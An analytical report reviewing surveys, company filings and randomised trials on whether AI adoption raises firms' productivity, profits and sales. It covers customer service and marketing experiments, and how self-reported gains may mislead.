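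Commercial interests make the surveys harder to trust. McKinsey advises companies on the transformations its survey recommends. ServiceNow sells an AI platform and urges leaders to unify their operations "on a single AI platform". CISR is an academic centre, but its funders include the consultancies PwC, Cognizant and AlixPartners. These interests do not make the findings false, but the sponsors have little reason to look for firms that followed the advice and gained nothing.

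### Scoring firms from their own filings

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses companies' annual filings instead of a questionnaire. It covers 510 current and former members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2016 to 2025. Listed companies in the US must describe their business each year in a document called a 10-K, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements in it, which gives them some reason not to exaggerate their use of AI.

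The researchers used a list of keywords to extract every paragraph about AI. They then gave those paragraphs to the language model GPT-5-mini with written criteria and asked for a single score from 1 to 5. They checked samples by hand and refined the criteria. In 2025, 18% of companies received a 1, 10% received a 4 and 11% received a 5. Technology companies made up two-thirds of those scoring 4 or 5.

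Data on revenue, staff and profit came from company accounts. Yu and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, after removing changes that affected all firms in the same year. The last two columns below give their estimates for firms outside the technology sector, relative to the same firm at a score of 1.

| Score | What the filing describes | Example from 2024 | Revenue per employee | Net profit margin |
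|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current use of AI | Everest | – | – |
| 2 | Exploration or early preparation | Best Buy | −4% | −1.7 points |
| 3 | AI in particular products or processes | Fiserv | −4% | −2.7 points |
| 4 | AI in production, with expected financial benefits | FedEx | −1% | +2.4 points |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and financial performance | Meta | 0% | +12.6 points |

Yu and colleagues conclude that AI adoption has no meaningful link with productivity. But firms at scores 2 and 3 had significantly lower revenue per employee than before, while firms at 4 and 5 did not differ significantly from those at 1. The estimates were even lower in the technology sector. The lack of a significant advantage at score 5 suggests that depth of use is not all that matters.

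That doesn't refute the shallow-use explanation, because the estimate is too imprecise. For non-technology firms at score 5, it is compatible with anything from a loss of about 7% to a gain of about 7%, a range that includes the possible gain of about 5% at a firm where nine in ten employees use AI. Pooling all sectors narrows the range and lowers its upper end to a gain of less than 2%. But technology companies at score 5 also employed over a third more people than they had at score 1, and a company that hires quickly usually adds staff before those staff bring in revenue.

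The results for profit margins are more favourable, with a dip at the early scores and a large rise at score 5. However, only 19 non-technology firms reached that score, and Yu and colleagues say a simple comparison of their average margins is not meaningful. In so small a group, individual companies can change the results considerably. Non-technology firms' stock market value relative to their assets appeared to be 23% lower at score 5 than at score 1, but leaving out two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, cut the difference to 13%.

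Another problem is that the score measures what companies write, which can change when their use of AI doesn't. American Water Works scored 3 in 2021 and 1 in every year since, though it is unlikely to have removed AI from its operations so abruptly. Apple scored 1 throughout, despite having sold phones with AI-based face recognition since 2017. Errors like these tend to hide real differences between firms.

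The criteria also mix using AI with selling to the AI industry. Amphenol, which makes connectors and sells many of them to AI data centres, rose from a score of 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025. Its sales could grow quickly even if its own staff never used AI. And because a score of 5 requires AI to be central to "financial performance", this measure also partly includes the outcome, though far less directly than the CISR model does.

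Yu and colleagues validated their scores against outside data. Industries with high average scores also had high adoption rates in the US Census Bureau's survey (a correlation of 0.76) and in payment records from the company Ramp (0.87 in 2025). These correlations show that the method correctly ranks software above utilities, but not that it can tell one utility from another, which a comparison of firms requires.

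Even perfect scores would not show whether AI adoption affects performance or performance affects adoption. Successful companies can afford more AI, which would make adoption look more beneficial than it is. Yu and colleagues note that, outside technology, companies with less productive staff may find AI more attractive. This would make adoption look less beneficial than it is. The sample also ends in 2025 and mostly covers years before generative AI, so it is weak evidence about AI agents. Tinkoff and colleagues found that, among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026.

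### What a predictive score would need

A maturity score could predict results only if researchers recorded it before the results came in, using questions about what a firm does rather than how well AI is working. McKinsey already has some of the data for this. Tinkoff and colleagues mention that 552 people answered both the 2025 and the 2026 surveys. They could check whether respondents whose organisations were scaling AI in 2025 were more likely to report a rise in EBIT a year later than those whose organisations were still piloting it. Yu and colleagues propose a similar check, comparing each year's results with the previous year's score. They warn that it would not settle whether maturity improves results, since a firm may invest in AI because it already expects a good year.

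The results should also come from accounts or tax records, so that a respondent's enthusiasm cannot affect both the maturity score and the measure of performance. McKinsey and ServiceNow could match survey answers to published accounts for respondents at listed firms. The questions would have to stay the same from year to year, and ServiceNow's have changed.

Finally, the researchers would need to compare high-scoring firms with lower-scoring firms of the same size, industry and earlier growth. Matching would still not account for the quality of management, which is hard to observe and probably affects both maturity and profit. Experiments that randomly choose which firms reorganise their work handle this problem better than any survey can, because well-run firms end up in both groups.

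## What do executives say AI has done for productivity and profit?

Very few firms introduce AI as an experiment, so most evidence about its results consists of managers' opinions. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of the respondents who used AI at work said it had made them more productive, while 89% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said it had not changed their firm's sales per employee. Much of the difference comes from the questions, since people can judge AI's effect on their own work far more easily than its contribution to a company's revenue.

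### Nine in ten executives see no effect

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their firms over the past three years and what they expected over the next three. So far, 89% had seen no effect on productivity and more than 90% had seen none on employment. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, reports an average productivity gain of 0.29% to date. If that average includes the firms that answered zero, the 11% that saw an effect had an average net gain of about 2.6%, which is plausible for a firm that uses AI fairly heavily.

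An executive who answers "no effect" may mean that AI changed nothing, or may have missed a small gain among ordinary movements in revenue. Many firms don't try to measure AI's effect. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, found that 44% of chief executives struggle to demonstrate AI's financial returns to stakeholders. If each of the 89% had an unnoticed gain of 0.5%, the average gain would be about 0.7% rather than 0.29%.

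The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026 about the previous three years, a period that began at about the time ChatGPT appeared, before any of the models that firms now use. Most of that period covers early chatbots, and it doesn't include the AI agents released during 2026. A firm that began to benefit only in the last few months of the period would have had little to report.

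The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. That productivity gain is nearly five times the effect so far, but less than half a percentage point a year. The employment cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028, and NBER reports that about two-thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people. American executives expected larger changes, with productivity up 2.25% and employment down 1.2%. American employees expected AI to raise productivity by only 0.9% and to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

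Managers' forecasts about AI have not been reliable so far. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14% reported such a decline, yet the share expecting one in the coming year had risen to 39%. Headcount is easier to predict than productivity because managers decide it themselves, so their productivity forecasts are probably no more reliable.

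The few firms that report job cuts seem to be the ones using AI more deeply. In a British Chambers of Commerce survey described in IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026), 95% of small and medium-sized firms using AI saw no effect on the size of their workforce. Etheridge and Morais, in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, used the Chambers' data on nearly 700 firms to separate those with AI systems built for their own operations from those using only general tools such as ChatGPT. Roughly one in five firms with their own systems had cut staff because of AI, compared with 3% of the others. This fits the shallow-use explanation, but only about one firm in ten had its own system, so probably only about 14 of those firms had cut staff.

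### Reported and implied gains

Baslandze and colleagues found a way to check executives' answers against each other. Around the end of 2025 they surveyed 748 senior finance executives in the United States, most of them chief financial officers. The median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue. They asked each executive how much AI had changed output per worker, which gives the *reported* gain. They also asked how much AI had changed the firm's revenue and how much it had changed employment, and from these two answers they calculated an *implied* gain:

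implied gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

Executives at large firms, those with at least 500 employees, expected AI to raise revenue by 1.83% in 2026 and reduce employment by 0.70%. Together, these imply a gain of about 2.53% in revenue per employee, more than a quarter of which would come from employing fewer people. At a firm with $200 million in revenue and 1,000 employees, revenue per employee would rise from $200,000 to about $205,100. When asked directly about output per worker, the executives expected a rise of 3.06%.

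The averages for all firms show a wider gap:

| | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gain | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied gain | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Weighting the answers to match the American economy changes none of these figures by more than 0.1 points. Leaving out firms that spent nothing on AI raises the implied gain for 2025 to between 0.8% and 1.5%, depending on the sector.

Most firms had no gain, reported or implied, in 2025. The median reported gain was zero, although at least a quarter of the executives reported a gain of around 3% or more. The implied gain was above zero at between a tenth and a quarter of firms. That range includes the 11% of executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had affected sales per employee, which is what the implied gain estimates. The two surveys therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Finance chiefs' answers are more likely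 to show a gain when the question is about output per worker than when it is about revenue and staff.

### Why the reported gain is larger

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay between higher productivity and higher sales, along with improvements in quality that have not yet raised revenue. In all four sectors they studied, the reported gain for 2025 was about the same as the implied gain expected for 2026, which is what a one-year delay would produce.

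However, the 2026 figure is a forecast, and the same people made it in the same questionnaire. An executive who believes AI is working but hasn't yet seen a financial gain will probably expect one next year. Baslandze and colleagues point out that finance chiefs in their survey have predicted their own firms' sales, prices and wages well. But those figures appear in the accounts, whereas nobody can directly observe how much revenue AI caused, even afterwards. Asking the same firms about 2026 again once the year is over would show whether they believe the gain arrived.

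The same gap could appear without any delay if staff lose time elsewhere or the firm lowers its prices. A manager may then see staff working faster while revenue per employee stays flat.

Executives' reasons for investing offer some evidence about which explanation applies. Among firms that invested in AI, those that did so mainly for production efficiency had reported gains 1.1 percentage points higher in 2025 than other investors, but their implied gains were no higher. Firms that put great weight on developing or improving products had reported gains 0.9 points higher and implied gains 0.8 points higher. A better product gives a firm more to sell, but saving time in the back office may not. Delay could still be part of the explanation, because the firms seeking efficiency expected a higher implied gain in 2026. These are correlations among about 360 firms, and the ones developing new products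 may have been growing faster anyway.

Rounding may also widen the gap. The executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which Baslandze and colleagues converted to the midpoint, 3%, and they counted "little to no change" as zero. Suppose AI raises a firm's revenue by 0.8% and reduces its employment by 0.8%. Its finance chief would probably choose "little to no change" for both, so the implied gain would be zero. But output per worker would have risen by about 1.6%, which falls in the "1 to 5%" range and counts as 3%. Baslandze and colleagues found similar results when they used the ends of the ranges instead of the midpoints, but that check would not detect this problem, since the firm would still show a reported gain of at least 1% and an implied gain of zero.

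Executives may also overestimate AI's effect on productivity. A finance chief who approved the AI budget has a reason to believe the money was well spent, and that belief can more easily influence an answer about productivity in general than one about revenue. But the implied gain, which Baslandze and colleagues call "measured" productivity in their summary, is not a measurement. It depends on the same person's opinion of how much revenue AI brought in. The gap between the two figures shows that executives' answers are inconsistent, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

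### Personal productivity and company profit

The gap is larger in McKinsey's survey. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's EBIT, the same share as a year earlier.

The 80% comes from 1,490 people who use AI in their own jobs. McKinsey showed them a list of possible experiences and asked which ones applied, so someone who saves ten minutes a week could tick the same box as someone who does twice as much work. Most of them were senior. Chief executives and other top officers made up 44%, other executives and senior managers another 28%, and employees who manage nobody only 13%. People at every level reported similar benefits, but 47% of middle managers and individual employees reported at least one strain from AI, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work,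 compared with 31% of senior people.

Both percentages can be accurate. In the hundred-person firm described earlier, all 40 users save time and could tick the box, but the firm's profit could go up or down depending on what happens to the saved hours. McKinsey's figures also suggest that some respondents treat a small effect on profit as no effect. Respondents who saw no contribution to EBIT still reported financial effects in individual business functions. Among all respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, about four in ten said it had lowered costs there, usually by 10% or less. A saving in one department raises the firm's profit unless something else cancels it, so respondents who reported savings but no contribution to EBIT must have been subtracting AI's costs elsewhere or ignoring savings too small to matter to the whole firm.

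Gartner (2025) found a similar split between employees and managers. In its July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, 62% said AI had saved them time and 7% said it had cost them time. But 88% of human resources leaders said their organisations had not gained significant business value from AI tools. The contrast exaggerates how much of the employees' gain fails to benefit the firm, because different people answered the two questions and "significant" business value is harder to achieve than saving some time.

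A British survey avoids the first of these problems because the same people judged both productivity and revenue. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), commissioned by what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports on telephone interviews with the person responsible for technology at each of 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Among businesses using AI, 56% said their employees' overall productivity had risen since they adopted it, 35% saw no change and 1% saw a fall. Only 12% reported higher revenue, and 77% reported no change.

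The wording of the question also affected answers within that survey. When asked about AI's impacts in general, 75% of adopters reported better workforce productivity, 19 points more than when asked about a change in overall productivity since adoption. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy PwC in which 56% of 4,454 chief executives had seen neither lower costs nor higher revenue from AI. At most 44% had therefore seen either, which is closer to McKinsey's result for profit.

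| Survey | What respondents judged | Share seeing a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Their own productivity | 80% |
| DSIT, 2025 | AI's impacts, including workforce productivity | 75% |
| DSIT, 2025 | Change in employees' overall productivity | 56% |
| PwC, cited by TechSpot | The firm's costs or revenue | At most 44% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Any contribution to EBIT | 37% |
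| DSIT, 2025 | The firm's revenue | 12% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2025–26 | Sales per employee over three years | At most 11% |

The last row covers all firms, including those that do not use AI, but even among users the share could be at most about one in six. That is well below the 56% of British adopters who saw higher productivity, although both groups were judging whole firms. One reason may be who answered, since a technology manager sees how staff work and may have chosen the tools, while a finance chief sees sales and payroll.

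### Did later adopters in Britain gain less?

When the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade repeated the British survey in early 2026, the share of businesses using AI had doubled from 16% to 32%, but the share of adopters reporting higher employee productivity had fallen from 56% to 50%. This fall looks odd because the models had improved in the meantime.

A change in the mix of adopters could explain the drop from 56% to 50%. If every firm that used AI in 2025 was still using it in 2026, and 56% of them still reported a gain, newcomers would make up half of all adopters. For the overall figure to be 50%, 44% of the newcomers would have to report a gain. That is plausible, because they had used AI for a year at most and probably included many firms with less obvious uses for it. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 51% of all businesses did not consider AI relevant to them.

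But the figure would also fall to 50% if early adopters became less enthusiastic. Firms can be excited by a new tool in its first months and then notice the time they spend correcting it. Separating the 2026 answers by the year each firm adopted AI would help to show which explanation is right, and interviewing the same firms twice would be better. Some of the fall may also be due to chance. The 2025 survey reached about 645 firms that had adopted AI, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for that year alone, and more after weighting.

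The share of all businesses seeing a gain from AI rose from about 9% in 2025 to 16% in 2026. The share of AI users seeing a gain fell from 56% to 50%, but the share of businesses using AI doubled from 16% to 32%.

### The claims that 95% or 97% of firms fail

The most repeated figure on AI's results comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project, which develops ways for AI agents to work together. According to TechSpot's summary, the report shows that 95% of AI implementations do not increase profits. News reports often described the 95% as the share of pilots that fail.

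The NANDA researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They counted a specialised AI tool as successful if users or executives said it had produced a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. They did not check company accounts. The headline about financial returns was therefore again based on opinions, with a demanding definition of success and a sample that does not represent firms in general.

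The 95% also overstates how often pilots fail, because it includes organisations that never ran one. According to the researchers, 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised or custom-built generative AI tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The success rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 25%. By contrast, nearly 40% of organisations reported that they had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT.

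Critics objected to the small sample and the loose definition of success. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is two or three of them. The report also recommended AI systems that learn and act on their own, and NANDA works on similar systems. The interviews are useful evidence that many firms struggled to get specialised tools into daily use in early 2025. But they cannot be used to estimate how many firms profit from AI, and they predate the agents that many firms have since adopted.

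In October 2026, Gartner produced an even lower figure. *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 97% of organisations cannot achieve their desired cost savings "through productivity alone". Reports differ on what the remaining 3% achieved. The headline of *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* (Kelly, 2026) is that just 3% of companies "have recorded cost savings". *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) describes the 3% as organisations that have met their productivity and savings goals, while TechSpot describes them as those exceeding their savings targets.

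These claims are very different. A firm that hoped to save $1 million and saved $900,000 belongs with the 97% by Gibson's wording, even though it recorded savings. A firm that met its target partly through higher productivity and partly by cancelling a software contract also belongs with the 97%. The result also depends on how much firms hoped to save. TechSpot reports that 77% of board members expect AI to deliver productivity and cost savings. If boards raise their targets, fewer firms will meet them even if every firm saves as much as before.

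TechSpot gives no sample size for the 3%, but it mentions a Gartner survey of 297 chief human resources officers, 78% of whom said their leaders did not agree on where AI creates value. If the 3% came from the same group, it would represent about nine people, and human resources officers may not be the best people to ask about a firm's total costs. Undefined thresholds are a wider problem with such announcements. TechInformed notes that Gartner's public release on another survey does not define the minimum for a "positive return".

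Gibson reports that 38% of companies are over budget on AI and 85% plan to spend more next year. Those plans do not fit the idea that AI has failed almost everywhere, although companies may be putting more money into failing investments. They may also want something other than lower costs, as most finance chiefs did when Baslandze and colleagues asked why they invested. Reducing labour costs ranked near the bottom of their reasons, well below improving production efficiency and decision-making.

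### How self-reports mislead

People can be badly wrong about what AI does for them, and their errors mostly inflate the gains they report for themselves and their staff. Programmers in one trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. People can easily remember a report that took minutes instead of an afternoon and forget the later corrections. The people most likely to answer a survey for a firm also often have a stake in the answer, because they chose the tools or approved the budget. DSIT warns that its figures are self-reported and may not accurately reflect real impacts.

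Other errors hide real gains, particularly in answers about the whole firm. Executives round small effects down to zero, and they may not know about staff who use chatbots without permission. They also have to imagine what would have happened without AI. If a firm and all its rivals adopt AI and cut their prices, the firm's sales per employee may stay flat, and the executive may conclude that AI did nothing, even though the firm might have lost customers to those rivals without it.

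Comparisons within a survey are more reliable than any single percentage because some of these biases cancel out. A technology manager's enthusiasm cannot easily explain why the same British adopters reported productivity gains almost five times as often as revenue gains. General optimism among McKinsey's respondents would affect the results in both years, so the fact that the figure stayed at 37% is more informative than the figure itself.

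Executives' answers are also good evidence against large, widespread gains before 2026. If AI had raised sales per employee by 10% at most firms, it is unlikely that nine in ten executives would have missed it, but they could easily have missed the 1% or 2% gain that workers' own estimates of saved time imply for a typical firm.

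## What does AI change in marketing, sales and customer service?

Survey answers about a whole firm can hide large differences between departments in what AI may be doing. Some of the best evidence on a single kind of work comes from marketing, sales and customer service, because a company can give an AI tool to a random half of its customers or service staff and compare them with the other half. These experiments have found gains in speed and sales. It is harder to tell whether the gains make an economy more productive, since a firm may be taking its extra sales from competitors.

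### Where firms use AI

More American firms use AI in sales and marketing than in any other business function. Among firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Distribution, production and sourcing came last. Since only 18% of firms used AI in any function, about 9% of all American firms used it in sales and marketing and 7% in IT. Some 117,000 businesses answered the survey, but they were only about a tenth of those asked.

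British surveys differ on whether businesses use AI more in marketing or in IT. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 72% of businesses that used AI or planned to use it named marketing, 72% named administration and 64% named IT. The UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* reports current use separately from plans and puts IT first, at 39%, with marketing and sales at 32%. Its figures come from 373 employers, so the seven-point gap is only just larger than chance would produce.

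Marketing probably ranks high because every firm has to sell something and much of the work is writing, which language models do well. Writing and editing is also workers' most common use of generative AI, at 85% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Far fewer firms employ a software engineer, so a survey that counts each firm once will find many more firms, such as cafés, using AI to draft social media posts than to write code.

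Marketing and sales loses its lead when it comes to AI agents. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 8% of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in marketing and sales, compared with 10% in software engineering and 9% in both service operations and product development. IT and knowledge management were highest, at 11–12%. The two-point gap between marketing and software engineering is only about 30 respondents, and it comes from technology companies, where 31% were scaling agents in software engineering and 16% in marketing and sales. Without those companies, the share is about 7% for both functions.

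American firms are more likely to use AI in marketing than in any other function, but they have not taken agents further there than in engineering. Large-scale use of agents is still rare in all these functions.

### Three reasons to use AI

Knowing the department isn't enough to predict the effect. A service chatbot can replace staff who answer complaints, which lowers costs, or it can answer shoppers' questions before they buy, which raises sales. Castellacci sorts AI applications by aim for this reason:

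| Aim | Example | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | A law firm buys a tool that flags unusual clauses in contracts | Lower costs, higher productivity |
| Market | A retailer buys a service that recommends products to each shopper | Higher sales |
| Search | A drug company screens compounds with AI | More innovation later |

He argues that the benefits of an AI application are easiest to show when the aim is efficiency, harder when it is to increase sales, and hardest when it is to discover something new. Savings appear in the firm's own costs, but extra sales also depend on customers and rivals, and a new drug may take years to earn anything.

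Most research can't separate these effects. Of the 44 firm-level studies that Castellacci reviewed, four recorded what firms were using AI for, and only one compared the effects of different uses. An average over all AI users therefore mixes firms trying to cut costs with firms trying to grow. The aim seems to matter, since the implied gains in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues were higher for product investment.

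British businesses more commonly use AI to improve efficiency. The ONS found in June 2026 that close to 60% of businesses using AI used it to improve their operations. Providing or personalising products and services came second, at about 31% among businesses with fewer than ten employees and less among larger ones. Fewer still used AI to develop new products or explore new markets.

Castellacci warns that buying standard customer-facing AI gives a firm no advantage over its competitors, because they can buy the same thing. Firms buy it to avoid falling behind. He expects more from unusual uses of bought technology, such as an insurance broker combining commercial language models into a new claims service and selling it to clients.

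### Customer service agents with an AI assistant

The best-known study of AI in customer service, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, looked at agents giving technical support to business customers. An assistant based on GPT suggested replies during their chats with customers. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, and less skilled and less experienced agents gained most. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed on average.

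A staged introduction is weaker evidence than a random one, because managers may decide who gets the tool first. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Taobao received about 400,000 requests a day for online help with problems like refunds and returns. Alibaba gave a random group of its human agents an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

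Agents with the assistant identified problems sooner and finished chats faster, and customers gave them higher ratings. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so the assistant had not helped agents solve more problems.

The assistant helped previously weaker agents most. The top fifth received lower ratings than comparable agents without the assistant, and more of their customers came back to customer service. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant in a chat spent longer away from that chat. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served these agents well. Alibaba built it in 2023, so newer models might diagnose problems better, but that would not necessarily fix the disruption to how top agents handle several chats.

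A 15% productivity gain in customer service is a much smaller gain for the whole firm. Suppose ten of the hundred employees in the earlier example handle customers' problems. If each handles 15% more problems per hour, the same workload needs 8.7 people, which frees 1.3% of the firm's labour. A firm that answers complaints faster doesn't receive more of them, so it gains financially only if it cuts hours, gives the staff other useful work or keeps customers who would otherwise have left.

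### Seven trials at an online retailer

Sales are closer to what executives and investors care about. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven randomised trials that a large cross-border shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The smallest involved about 30,000 customers and the largest more than 13 million. Prices were the same for both groups in each trial. Five of the trials measured sales:

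| What AI did | What the other group got | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | An automatic notice that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreted and translated search terms | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Wrote product descriptions | The existing description, if there was one | +2.1% |
| Wrote messages sent to customers' phones | Messages written by staff | +1.6%, not significant |
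| Rewrote product titles for Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | −4.5%, not significant |

The size of the effect seems to depend mostly on what AI replaced. The chatbot had the largest effect, and it replaced nothing, since the platform kept its few human agents for problems after a sale. The search tool was tested in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the old system had handled badly. In advertising, the alternative to AI was text that people had already written, and the trials found no significant effect on sales.

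Customers notified that nobody can help may leave in annoyance, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. In further trials that addressed this problem, customers served by the chatbot, with a human to take over when necessary, spent 11.5% more than customers served only by humans, although the result is only weakly significant. Fang and colleagues treat it as a cautious estimate of what AI adds.

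The 16.3% increase is also from a small base. Customers in the comparison group spent an average of $1.68 during the trial, because about 94% of them bought nothing. The chatbot raised that average by 27 cents by increasing the share of enquirers who bought something from about 6.0% to 7.3%. The average order size did not change significantly.

Fang and colleagues add up the four uses with positive estimates and get roughly $5 in extra sales per customer per year, about 6% of the growth in online spending per user worldwide between 2023 and 2024. The sum includes the phone messages, whose effect on sales could be zero. However, only about 40% of the customers in that trial's AI group received AI-written messages, so the full effect may be larger than the 1.6% in the table.

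These figures are for sales, before subtracting the cost of building and running the AI, and they come from uses that managers had picked as promising. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform and a third was its employee. On the other hand, the trials used early models. They also did not test whether several applications work better together, and the platform went from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 by 2025.

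### Fifty versions of an advertisement

A newer experiment had better results with advertising. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a generative model proposed variations on advertisements written by people. A second model, trained on the results of past campaigns, ranked the variations, and the generative model used the ranking to produce improved versions. The researchers then showed 50 versions to real audiences. AI had refined all six top performers, and the best had 45.1% higher engagement than the best version written by a person.

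People can respond to an advertisement and buy nothing, so engagement does not measure sales. Comparing only the best version from each side also favors the side that entered more versions, because some do well by luck.

The ranking model's failure may be the more useful result. The version it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50 in the live test, so a company that relied on its ranking would have run one of the worst advertisements. AI made it easy to write many versions, but identifying the good ones required the live test.

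This may help explain why the Google advertisements with AI titles received fewer views and clicks in the retail trials. The platform replaced each seller's title with an AI version without first testing which titles worked. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model, which nobody had tuned for advertising, dropped keywords that shoppers search for.

Firms also need a large audience to test marketing messages. A platform that can reach 13 million people in a day will quickly learn which of 50 messages works. A shop with a few hundred customers can generate the same 50 messages but will struggle to tell which ones work and which did well by chance. AI marketing may therefore favour large firms even when small ones can afford the same tools.

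### Customers taken from a rival

All of these sales experiments compare customers of one company, so they can't show where the extra money came from. That matters a great deal for productivity.

Suppose two shoe shops, A and B, each have 100 employees and $20 million in yearly sales, and people in their town spend a fixed $40 million a year on shoes. Shop A starts using AI to write and target its advertisements, and $1 million of spending moves from B to A.

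| | A's sales per employee | B's sales per employee | Both shops together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI marketing | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Only A uses it | $210,000 | $190,000 | $200,000 |
| Both use it equally well | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

A's 5% gain is real, and it would show up both in a randomised trial on A's customers and in A's accounts. But the town still buys the same number of shoes from the same 200 workers. When B buys the same software, each shop's sales return to where they started, and both shops now pay for AI. Neither can cancel it without losing customers to the other. Castellacci expects firms to buy standard customer-facing tools defensively in this way.

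Surveys can miss B's loss. After the first step, A's owner would report that AI had raised sales per employee by 5%. B's owner, who doesn't use AI, would probably report no effect. The average of the two answers is a gain of 2.5%, although the shops together gained nothing.

Gains of this kind also fade as adoption spreads, so early results are a poor guide to later ones. Fang and colleagues warn that more intense competition could offset the gains in their own trials once the whole industry uses AI. Their trials could not test this because each gave AI to less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers.

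In another of the platform's trials, the gain was even more clearly a transfer. Shoppers can ask their bank to reverse a card payment, and sellers can contest the request, but sellers on the platform had left more than half of these disputes unanswered. When AI agents prepared the defence, the success rate rose by 15%. A seller who wins keeps money that would otherwise have gone back to the shopper. If the claim was fraudulent, that result is fairer and may discourage fraud, but it creates no new goods or services.

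### When extra sales are a real gain

The shoe shops are an extreme case, because the example assumes that total spending is fixed and that A's marketing does nothing for the people who see it. Either assumption can be false in real markets.

AI can help people find things they want. A Polish speaker whose search used to return the wrong products may now find the right one. Before the trials, nearly half of the products the platform sold directly had little or no written description. Newer and less active customers responded most, as we would expect if AI removed obstacles that regular shoppers had already learned to get around. But inexperienced shoppers may also be easier to persuade, and Fang and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

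The return rate fell by 3.9% with the AI product descriptions and by 11.4% with the AI phone messages, and customers' ratings did not get worse in any of the trials that recorded them. This suggests that AI did not lead people to buy things they regretted. Fewer returns are also a productivity gain in the strict sense, because a returned parcel takes work to ship, inspect and restock but produces no sale.

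Cheaper service can also benefit customers through lower prices. If AI lets every shoe shop answer questions with fewer staff, competition should turn some of the saving into cheaper shoes, and the workers no longer needed can produce something else. The economy could gain even when A takes customers from B. Suppose A serves them with its existing 100 staff, and B cuts five of its 100 jobs because it has less to do. The town then gets the same shoes from 195 workers instead of 200, and the economy gains whatever the other five go on to make.

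New demand is the most favourable case. If A's marketing had brought in $1 million that nobody would otherwise have spent on shoes, and B had lost nothing, sales per employee across both shops would have risen to $205,000. But households have limited budgets, so some of that money would probably have gone to restaurants or clothes shops instead. An experiment inside one company would find the same 5% gain in all these cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to track what the customers spent everywhere else, or give AI to all the competing firms in some places and to none in others.

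Some benefits, such as a shorter wait for an answer, would never appear as sales, which is a measurement problem for national statistics.

### Reported effects differ little between functions

Tinkoff and colleagues asked people whose organisations regularly used AI in a business function how it had changed that function's costs and revenue over the past year. If AI were especially useful in marketing, respondents should report larger effects there than in engineering.

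| Function | Any fall in costs | Fall of more than 10% | Any rise in revenue | Rise of more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and sales | 34% | 11% | 37% | 16% |
| Service operations | 38% | 13% | 31% | 12% |
| Software engineering | 33% | 13% | 31% | 16% |
| Product and service development | 31% | 13% | 36% | 18% |

Marketing and sales has the highest share of respondents reporting any rise in revenue, six points above software engineering. Even with 500 respondents for each function, chance could produce a gap of nearly that size. The whole gap comes from rises of 5% or less, since 16% of respondents in both functions reported a larger rise. Rises above 10% were more common in software engineering (11%) than in marketing and sales (7%). The two functions are closer on costs, where they differ by one point.

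The pattern roughly fits the aims of firms described in Castellacci. Service operations, where firms mostly want to save money, ranks higher for cost savings than for revenue gains, while marketing and product development rank higher for revenue gains. But in every function in the table, most respondents reported no fall in costs and no rise in revenue, or did not know.

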